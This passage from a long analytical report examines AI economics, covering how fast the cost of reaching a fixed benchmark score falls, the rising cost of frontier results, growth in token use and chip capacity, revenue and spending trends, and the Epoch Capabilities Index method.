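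The 900× estimate rests on even less evidence. Judging by the fitted prices in Epoch AI's table, it comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months across four models. The last was Phi 4, part of a Microsoft series that is trained heavily on synthetic data and may be better at benchmarks than at other work. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not persist.

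The rate of decline also depends on the start date. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a figure from Stanford's AI Index that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 21×/year. The same two prices, $20 and $0.07, appear in Epoch AI's table, so this figure is not independent evidence. The first tenfold cut came within about three months, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Measured from that release, the price fell about 8×/year. Both annual rates are calculated from the prices and dates.

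### What it costs to run the whole test

These rates are all for price per token, so they miss changes in how many tokens a model needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. The team collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived Artificial Analysis pages, using the cheapest provider for each model. They multiplied these by the number of tokens, including reasoning tokens, that each model used when Epoch AI tested it. A model counts again whenever its price changes, so the 138 data points for GPQA Diamond come from 93 models.

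For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which accounts for scores being limited to the range 0% to 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost for models with the same score.

The main sample includes only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost, which could be called best-value models. The other two benchmarks were a set of practice problems for the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run.

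| Benchmark | Models | Annual fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Best-value | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 |
| | Best-value, open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2× to 9.6× | 35 |
| | All | 3.8× | 2.1× to 6.8× | 135 |
| AIME | Best-value | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 |
| | Best-value, open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9× to 11.3× | 30 |
| | All | 7.0× | 3.7× to 13.2× | 109 |
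| SWE-bench Verified | Best-value | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 13 |
| | All | 1.6× | 0.4× to 6.9× | 21 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the best-value results as a price fall of 5× to 10× per year. The SWE-bench estimate adds almost no evidence, because it has only 13 data points and its interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

The best-value sample is biased towards falling prices, because a later model can only enter it by being cheaper or better than each model before it. This sample makes sense for customers who can switch to the best deal, but it overstates progress for the typical model, since prices fall more slowly when all models are included.

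These rates are far below the top of Epoch AI's range. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out the steep price cuts of 2023, and have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. But like Epoch AI, they found that costs fell faster at higher scores. On GPQA, the cost fell 31×/year in the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7×/year in the lowest. A newly achieved score is expensive at first, so its price has further to fall.

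To find how much of the decline came from better methods, the researchers first had to remove the effect of competition. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The fall in open-weight prices should then mostly reflect technical progress. They also removed hardware progress, using an older Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, or 1.43×/year. The two main benchmarks break down like this (the competition factors are arithmetic):

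| Benchmark | Competition | Hardware | Better methods | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× | 5.3× |
| AIME | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× | 11.7× |

That leaves about 3×/year for algorithms, broadly defined to include better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Using the newer figure of 1.49×/year for chip performance per dollar hardly changes this, but the choice of models changes it a lot. The 3× figure applies only to the best-value open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2×/year, less than hardware progress alone should have delivered.

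### A price index for the whole market

Statistical agencies usually track each product's own price from month to month, a method economists call a matched-model index. This works badly for AI. If a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and a year later adds a much better one at the same price, the index shows no decline, even though $10 now buys far more.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared that method with a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores and fitted:

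log(price) = α + β · capability + δ(month)

β is the extra price that buyers pay for a more capable model, and the monthly terms δ trace the price of a token from a model of constant capability. Zhu refitted the equation in overlapping 13-month windows, because the premium for capability shrank over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms). The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell 1.7×/year, with a range of 1.1× to 2.4× (arithmetic). The average posted price rose by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms), so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices.

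This decline is much slower than 5× to 10×, partly because Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while the other studies follow the cheapest way to reach a score. The index also starts in 2025, after some of the largest price cuts. In addition, its equation counts even a large improvement in the models on sale as a modest price cut, because one standard deviation of capability added only about 75% to a model's price in a typical window (arithmetic from the median β of 0.56). A fixed-score study counts the full drop from the launch price of the first model to reach that score.

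But averaging over the whole market does not explain all of the gap. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. It fell 1.6× per year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3× per year for the 75th percentile (converted from logarithms). As with GPT-4's GPQA score, models at these levels may already have been so cheap that their prices had little room to fall.

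Among 56 models with 2025 usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter, prices fell 7×/year unweighted and about 22×/year when weighted by use (converted). The sample is small, the intervals are wide, and OpenRouter's customers may be unusually quick to switch models. Still, if customers move to cheap new models faster than the market average suggests, an unweighted index understates how much the prices they pay fall.

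Any annual rate also depends heavily on the dates chosen, because the decline was uneven. February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline, mainly because DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5 arrived. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the calculation one month later lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Prices may have started falling again since then, as PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks.

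The first version of the paper, from August 2026, gave a faster headline rate of 0.73. It included August prices, which Zhu took from live websites instead of archived pages, and most of the listings changed along with the source. Models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero, so the apparent fall came largely from the change in what he was measuring. The data in the November revision end in July.

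The revision also withdraws the first version's claim that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Artificial Analysis had counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. The three per-task indices now show annual logarithmic changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, over periods with different starting dates. All three intervals include zero, so the data don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

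Zhu's capability scale is another source of uncertainty. Six of its ten main benchmarks showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the rate of price decline from between 0.51 and 0.89 to between 0.34 and 0.38, with each range depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability scores. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, so it can change even when the ranking barely does.

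The most recent estimate is that the cost of reaching a given performance level has fallen about 13× per year since 2023. Zhu attributes this estimate to Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who searched for the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their list, too few to test the estimate.

### The best result gets more expensive

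The cost of achieving the top score, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks became 3× to 18× more expensive each year. This range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark during the period. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

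Most of the increase probably comes from longer reasoning. The benchmarks did not change, so the higher cost must come from more tokens per question, a higher price per token or both. In Zhu's data, which cover a later period, the average posted price hardly changed. If that also held for the record-holding models, their token use per question grew by roughly 3× to 18× a year. However, some early reasoning models had unusually high token prices, which would make the true growth in tokens smaller.

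Higher spending could mean that part of the progress on benchmarks was simply bought. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with two regressions. The first measured how fast scores rose over time. The second added the cost of the run, to measure how fast scores rose among models that cost the same. The table shows the results for the best-value models, with the last two columns translating them into scores for a model that starts at 50% (arithmetic):

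| Benchmark | Yearly gain in logit(score) | Yearly gain at constant cost | 50% becomes, after a year | 50% becomes, at constant cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 79% | 66% |
| AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 | 93% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |

With cost held constant, about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond remains, compared with more than four-fifths on the other two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. On AIME, a $0.10 run at one point matched what a $1.00 run had achieved about three months earlier.

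The GPQA finding doesn't hold for the seven record-holders, whose scores rose at the same rate whether or not the regression allowed for cost. For the five AIME record-holders, allowing for cost made progress look faster, which would mean that spending more lowered the score. That is hard to believe and suggests that five models are too few for this kind of test. The SWE-bench result has the same problem as before, with 13 data points and a standard error about half the size of the first figure.

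The test also measures cost in dollars, not tokens, so a model that uses three times as many reasoning tokens at a third of the price per token counts as costing the same. Progress "at constant cost" can therefore include a lot of extra reasoning if the price per token falls.

### Is longer reasoning a lasting cost?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that progress from longer reasoning is worth less than progress from training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he described the shift then under way from using ever more compute to train models to using more compute for each answer. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later use. If a training improvement costs $100 million and the model handles 10 billion requests, it adds one cent to each. Longer reasoning adds a cost to every request, which doesn't shrink as the number of requests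 grows.

Ord later extended the argument to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, summarizes his reasoning. Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which developers must pay for to get the benefit. He also argued that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns, comparing two charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

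The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 (100²) times more reinforcement learning. If that is right, and if reinforcement learning is already near the limit of how far it can be scaled up, most further gains will have to come from paying more for each answer.

Denain agreed that new abilities often need long and expensive answers at first, but disputed that the expense lasts. He compared two models on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

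The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 and the cost by a factor of about 3, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. The price per token rose while the price of a fixed capability fell, the reverse of the usual pattern, so the token price can be misleading in both directions. A threefold fall in eight months is 5.2×/year, close to the GPQA estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, but it is based on a single pair of models.

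The cost of a given result can fall in several ways. Developers can distil a larger model into a smaller one. They can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and newer chips make each token cheaper to produce. Denain estimated that, overall, the cost falls "very roughly" 5× to 10× per year. At the faster rate, a job that required a $50,000 run would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

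He listed reasons for caution too. Models below a certain size may never be good at long, varied tasks, which would limit how far the price could fall. Heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and their benchmark scores overstate their ability. He also considered Epoch AI's own 9× to 900× result weak evidence for his case, because it leaves out reasoning models and is especially likely to be distorted by models trained to do well on the tests.

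Epoch AI mainly replies that there is little evidence that reinforcement learning has poor returns. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from. The training algorithm can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently at first, when it was a small part of the total.

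More training still seems to reduce the need for long answers. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up the difference. In that analysis, models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, and longer reasoning stopped helping beyond a certain point, so developers can't replace training with longer answers indefinitely.

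Both Ord and Denain can be right, because they describe different customers. Someone who needs a particular result pays less for it every year, while someone who always wants the best model keeps paying the launch price, which has been rising. If the cost of the best result grows r-fold a year and the cost of a fixed score then falls f-fold a year, today's best result takes ln r / ln f years to become as cheap as the best result was a year ago. That is about six months with r = 3 and f = 10, and about 22 months with r = 18 and f = 5. The high cost of any one ability is therefore temporary, but a company that competes by having the best model could face high costs for as long as these trends last.

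### Fixed score or fixed spending

An evaluator who wants to compare two models fairly has to decide what to hold constant. In a July 2026 note, METR treats a model's score as a curve that depends on how much the user spends. One can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix the score and compare spending. Take these invented curves:

| Spending per task | $1 | $2 | $10 | $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
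| Old model's score | 40% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| New model's score | 45% | 50% | 60% | 75% |

The new model scores 5 points higher than the old one at $1 per task and 25 points higher at $100. The price of a 50% score has fallen fivefold, from $10 to $2. No such drop can be calculated for a 75% score, because the old model could not reach 75% at any price in the table.

Comparing scores at fixed spending works well when extra spending soon stops helping, because any reasonable budget then gives about the same score. It works less well for systems that keep improving with much more spending, because the budget largely determines their scores. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding competitions, scored nearly 0% with one try, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million.

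Price studies compare costs at a fixed score, so an annual price fall of 5× or 10× leaves out newer models' ability to do things that older models could not do at any price. METR cites a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which found that the gains between generations came mainly from models completing more tasks more reliably, and less from greater efficiency. Folkerts and colleagues tested models on simulated cyberattacks and found both kinds of improvement.

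Failed attempts also cost money, so one measure divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a $0.10 attempt succeeds one time in five, a correct answer costs $0.50 on average. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues (2025) used this measure and found that prices fell 24.5× a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2× a year on a harder one, a nearly eightfold difference in rate.

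### Longer tasks take more tokens

A higher bill may also mean that the model did more work. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that what matters is the AI's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

Suppose a professional earns $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $40, the cost per task rises eightfold but is still 5% of the human cost. Greenblatt sees this as a bigger job taking more work, just as it would for a person. If the successor needs $400 for the eight-hour task, the share rises to 50%. Gains that raise the share this much can't continue for long, because the model would soon cost more than the person.

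Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, after which each further gain takes disproportionately more compute. In fields where answers are easy to check, he suggests, eight times the compute might then double the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, tasks eight times as long would take 512 times the compute. More capable models can handle longer tasks before costs start to rise disproportionately. Greenblatt thinks most progress in 2025 came from this shift and not from spending a larger share of what a human would cost for the same work. He makes an exception for results such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably did take much more compute relative to human effort. His charts illustrate the idea with made-up data, so they are not evidence for it.

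The argument doesn't explain the rising costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A GPQA question takes a person as long in 2025 as it did in 2024, so when the cost of the record run rises 3× to 18×, its ratio to the human cost rises by the same factor. That ratio may have started so low that AI is still far cheaper than a person, but the record-holders on these benchmarks used more compute for the same work.

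The argument fits METR's tasks better, because models have been completing longer ones. A reader of Greenblatt's article proposed checking whether the cost of completing these tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. Since 2024, the time horizon has grown about 17×/year. If the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability grew more slowly than that, AI was becoming cheaper relative to people, even as each run became more expensive. The 3× to 18× range comes from different tasks, so it can't be used as the missing cost figure. Ord has examined the cost of running models on METR's tasks, but Denain points out that every model in that comparison was among the best at its release. The comparison therefore leaves out the cheaper models that could later do the same tasks.

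## Growth in tokens, usage and spending

The number of tokens AI models process is growing about 10× per year, compared with 5× for training compute. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated the token growth rate in May 2026 from two totals, both of which had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Google had recently said that its products were processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, which works out to about 3 quadrillion a month. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. The growth rate is rough because it relies on Google's claim about its own products and an outside estimate.

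### What a token total contains

Token totals normally include both input, the text given to a model, and output, the text it generates. Emberson and Sevilla assumed eight input tokens for every output token, so about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens would be output. At 25 to 1, a typical ratio for coding agents, only about 46 million would be output (our calculation).

Agents raise the number of input tokens quickly because they work in many steps and usually resend the whole conversation to the model at each one. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 1,000 tokens per step. After 50 steps the conversation is 60,000 tokens long, but the model has received 1.7 million tokens of input. After 100 steps it has received 6 million, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the total by 3.4. Caching lets the provider skip most of the repeated computation,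 but the cached tokens still count towards the total.

Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Agents overtook people in token use there in February 2026, and by August they were using about 7.3 trillion tokens a day, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. By our calculation, OpenRouter's traffic is about 2% of Exponential View's worldwide total, so the split elsewhere could be quite different.

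A few heavy users can also add a great deal to token use. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes about 100 coding agents that one developer, Peter Steinberger, ran for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests and cost $1.3 million. By simple arithmetic, that is an average of 79,000 tokens per request, and about 5,000 people working this way would match Google's total.

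Google probably processes more tokens than any other company because it puts AI summaries in its search results. A summary from a small model takes far less computation per token than a coding agent running on a frontier model, but a token from either counts the same, so tenfold growth in tokens doesn't necessarily mean tenfold growth in computation.

### Comparing demand with the supply of chips

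Emberson and Sevilla wanted to know whether the supply of chips could keep up with this growth. They estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running the open model Kimi K2.6, the case described in the section on chips. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and each user had to receive at least 35 tokens per second. The last column below divides the worldwide total of 5 billion tokens per second into input and output at each row's ratio, then compares the output with what the chips could produce (arithmetic):

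| Prompt length | Possible output per second | Share needed for all the world's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 8% |

By these figures there was plenty of capacity, but real capacity was tighter because companies also need chips for research and training, the leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and demand peaks during the day.

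The warning of a shortage came from a different estimate of demand, which assumed that software engineers everywhere would use AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around 1 million output tokens per person per day at the coding-agent ratio. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all engineers used AI at these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000-token prompts, the chips could not meet the upper part of that range.

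The top of the range is hard to believe as an estimate of demand at current prices. It is based on about 14 million engineers each spending $300 a day, which comes to more than $1 trillion over 250 working days. Apple's $300 was also a limit, and typical spending may have been much lower. Meta's figure may be inflated too, because some companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible in early 2026. Amazon and Meta had internal leaderboards of token use until May.

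Emberson and Sevilla estimate that capacity grows 3.4× a year for a fixed model and prompt length, while demand grows about 10× a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9× a year. At these rates, if demand started at 3% to 8% of capacity, it would catch up in two to three years. If it started near 4 billion long-prompt tokens per second, the shortage had already begun. Epoch AI later estimated that agentic capacity grew 4.6× in a year. At that rate, the ratio would rise 2.2× a year, and demand would take longer to catch up.

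Emberson and Sevilla had doubts about the comparison. They didn't know which models produced the tokens or how much prompts had lengthened, and price cuts had boosted demand during the period. More efficient models also raise demand for compute by making new uses worthwhile, but lower it by letting customers replace a large model with a small one. That replacement probably explains much of the token growth. If tokens grew 10× while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4×, and language models kept the same share of the chips, the average token must have needed about a third as much compute by the end of the period.

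### Signs of a shortage

Emberson and Sevilla expected that if demand outgrew capacity, tokens from large models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Signs of a shortage had already appeared when they wrote. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run out faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May.

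Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, told Scientific American that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same flat subscription. At first, he said, companies preferred to limit heavy users rather than raise prices, so that everyone could have access, but he expected them to raise prices eventually.

Token prices then fell. The best evidence comes from Ramp, a corporate card and expense company that can see what its business customers pay for AI. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. A different price index, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, fell from over $2 in June to $0.99 on 5 September. OpenAI cut the price of one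 smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%.

Customers moved to smaller models, as predicted. Frontier models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. But the shift coincided with price cuts and tighter company budgets, rather than the price increase that was expected to cause it. New frontier models raised average prices at launch, and prices later gradually fell back.

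Some AI services still limited use. In November, subscribers to Grok Bot, an agent service from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, were using up their weekly allowances days early, and Musk wrote that the service cost far too much to run for the revenue it earned. Falling token prices don't rule out a shortage of chips, because providers can run short of capacity for flat-rate customers while competition pushes down the price of metered tokens. Chip rental prices would be a more direct test, but the 30% increase dates from before most of the token price cuts.

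### Coding agents at OpenAI

The fastest growth on record is in one company's use of its own product. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company published how much its researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices it charges outside customers. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gave figures for October. The September values below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the first two rows from a description of OpenAI's chart by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison:

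| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | about $50 | |
| June | about $150 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median rose 16-fold between June and October, which works out to one doubling a month. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same rate in early October by fitting lines with break points. This method works well for detecting a recent acceleration, but there are few data points after the last break from which to measure it.

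The increase was also uneven. According to Willison (2026), the median stayed between $150 and $165 from June into July, then rose to around $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase was a one-time jump. A newer model with a higher list price would raise the dollar figure even if researchers used no more tokens.

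Token counts show that price can't explain everything, though. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, before the jump in July. That works out to a doubling time of 1.2 months or less. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, and no outsider has checked the data.

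By October, the median researcher's usage was growing more slowly, by 62% in a month, which means doubling about every 1.4 months. Usage at the 90th percentile more than doubled that month. If the median kept doubling monthly, it would reach nearly $10 million per researcher per day by October 2027 (our calculation). At that rate, ten researchers would use as much in a year as OpenAI expects to earn in 2026. OpenAI's staff also don't pay list prices and have unusually good access to computing, so even a correct growth rate for them would be weak evidence about other companies.

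### Revenue, investment and users

AI companies usually report revenue as an unaudited run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often the latest month multiplied by 12. Anthropic's run rate grew about 10× in 2025, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. If it kept tripling every quarter, it would grow about 80× a year, which Epoch AI considered almost certainly unsustainable.

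The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale in November gave revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. That is equivalent to $32.6 billion a year, which is between the run rates reported for the start of the year and for May, so those run rates look broadly right. About 80% of the revenue came from metered use, which makes it sensitive to changes in token prices and volumes.

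OpenAI said that its run rate grew more than 70% in the third quarter of 2026, which would compound to about 8×/year if it continued. It has told investors to expect slower growth over a longer period, with revenue tripling from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. The company reports 1.2 billion weekly users, presumably most of them on ChatGPT. Ten times as many users would exceed the world's population, so continued tenfold growth in tokens has to come mainly from heavier use per person and from agents.

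Investment grows much more slowly than use, but from a much larger base. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 20 times OpenAI's expected revenue (our calculation). *The Epoch Brief* (2026), using Epoch AI's own count, projected $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. A later issue projected that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or use their savings to keep increasing spending.

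Adoption by ordinary businesses is slower still. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites a US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The table puts these series side by side (annual factors are arithmetic, except for Anthropic's):

| Measure | Change | Annual growth | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
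| Active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | more than 5×, first half of 2026 | over 25× | company data |
| Anthropic's run rate | 10×, during 2025 | 10× | unaudited |
| OpenAI's run rate | up 70%, third quarter of 2026 | 8× | unaudited |
| Share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic | 16.6% to 44.8%, year to October 2026 | 2.7× | payment records |
| Capital spending of four largest firms | $410 billion to $725 billion, 2025 to 2026 | 1.8× | company plans for 2026 |
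| Share of US firms using AI | 18% to 22%, eight months | 1.35× | official survey |
| Share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI | 40.6% in both years, to October 2026 | none | payment records |

New products can multiply quickly because they start from a small base, but a share that is already 40% can grow at most 2.5-fold. The growth in tokens and revenue therefore comes largely from existing customers using AI more. This growth is also highly concentrated. Ramp estimates that the top 1% of AI spenders account for roughly 80% of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

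### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that as tokens get cheaper, companies run more agents and automate more work, so their total bill goes up (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). He sees the same paradox in AI that the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865, when coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine did the same work with less coal.

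Whether that happens depends on how strongly customers respond to price. If P is the price and customers buy a quantity proportional to P^(−ε), total spending is proportional to

P × P^(−ε) = P^(1−ε)

If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 2, halving the price quadruples use and doubles spending. If ε is 0.5, halving the price raises use by only 41% and cuts spending by 29%. Jevons's paradox requires an elasticity above 1.

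Figures from the consulting firm Bain, which Rogelberg cites, and from Ramp give a rough idea of the response. Where a source gives two of the three changes, the third is arithmetic, as is the elasticity:

| Period | Price per token | Tokens used | Spending | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to December 2025 (Bain) | −50% | +450% | +175% | 2.5 |
| September to October 2026 (Ramp) | −21% | +29% | +1.65% | 1.1 |
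| Month to 15 November 2026 (Ramp) | −12% | +27% | +12% | 1.9 |

These numbers probably overstate the effect of price, because use would have grown even if prices had stayed the same. Bain's analysts attribute much of the 2025 increase to customers upgrading to newer models and to agents that use more tokens per request. An elasticity estimate should leave out that growth, but the published figures don't separate it out.

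Ramp's data provide the main evidence that the paradox weakened in autumn 2026. Spending on tokens rose 42% in July, then just 1.5% across August and September, even though volumes kept rising. Spending per employee among the top 1% of customers fell nearly 10% in August. In November, Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that the Jevons paradox "broke" over the previous two months, though he said this might be temporary. But the top customers' spending per employee had reached a new record in October, and the mid-November figures suggest renewed growth.

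Customers probably used frontier models more in this period, even though these models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45%. With that drop, the number of frontier tokens stays the same if total use rises 18%. Total use must have risen by more than that, because spending was roughly flat while average prices fell 22% for Anthropic and 38% for OpenAI between the start of August and early September.

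Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall in average prices both to price cuts and to companies steering employees towards cheaper models. When a company replaces a $5 model with a $1 model for the same work, its average price and its spending both fall by 80%. That can look like a weak response to a price cut, even though neither model got cheaper.

Fixed budgets also stop cheaper tokens from raising spending. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. For an employee at the cap, a price cut buys more tokens but leaves the bill the same, so the elasticity is exactly 1. Unpredictable bills also limit use. In a survey of 2,063 developers by research firm SlashData, 34% said difficulty estimating costs in advance limited how much they let agents do on their own, according to @IT's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」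 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる*.

Human attention may limit token use more than price does. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. If agents were increasingly working without supervision, the weekend share should have risen. The decline is compatible with OpenRouter's finding that agents use most tokens, because agents that employees start on weekdays add to weekday use. As long as people have to start and check the work, cheaper tokens can raise use only as far as employees can find more tasks to hand over.

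## How fast capability scores rise, and where they disagree

Token counts and revenue measure how much people use AI models, not how much better the models have become. Benchmarks measure improvement more directly, but each covers only a narrow range of ability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath's very difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was far more capable. Recent models all score close to 100% on old, easy tests. The ECI and METR's time horizon are meant to measure progress over a much wider range.

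### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

In the Rosetta Stone method, on which the ECI is based, Ho and colleagues give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assume that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large when a benchmark's questions are similarly hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

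This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for two invented tests, and an old model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%, the model's ability is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its ability is 2 units above the old model's. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy test.

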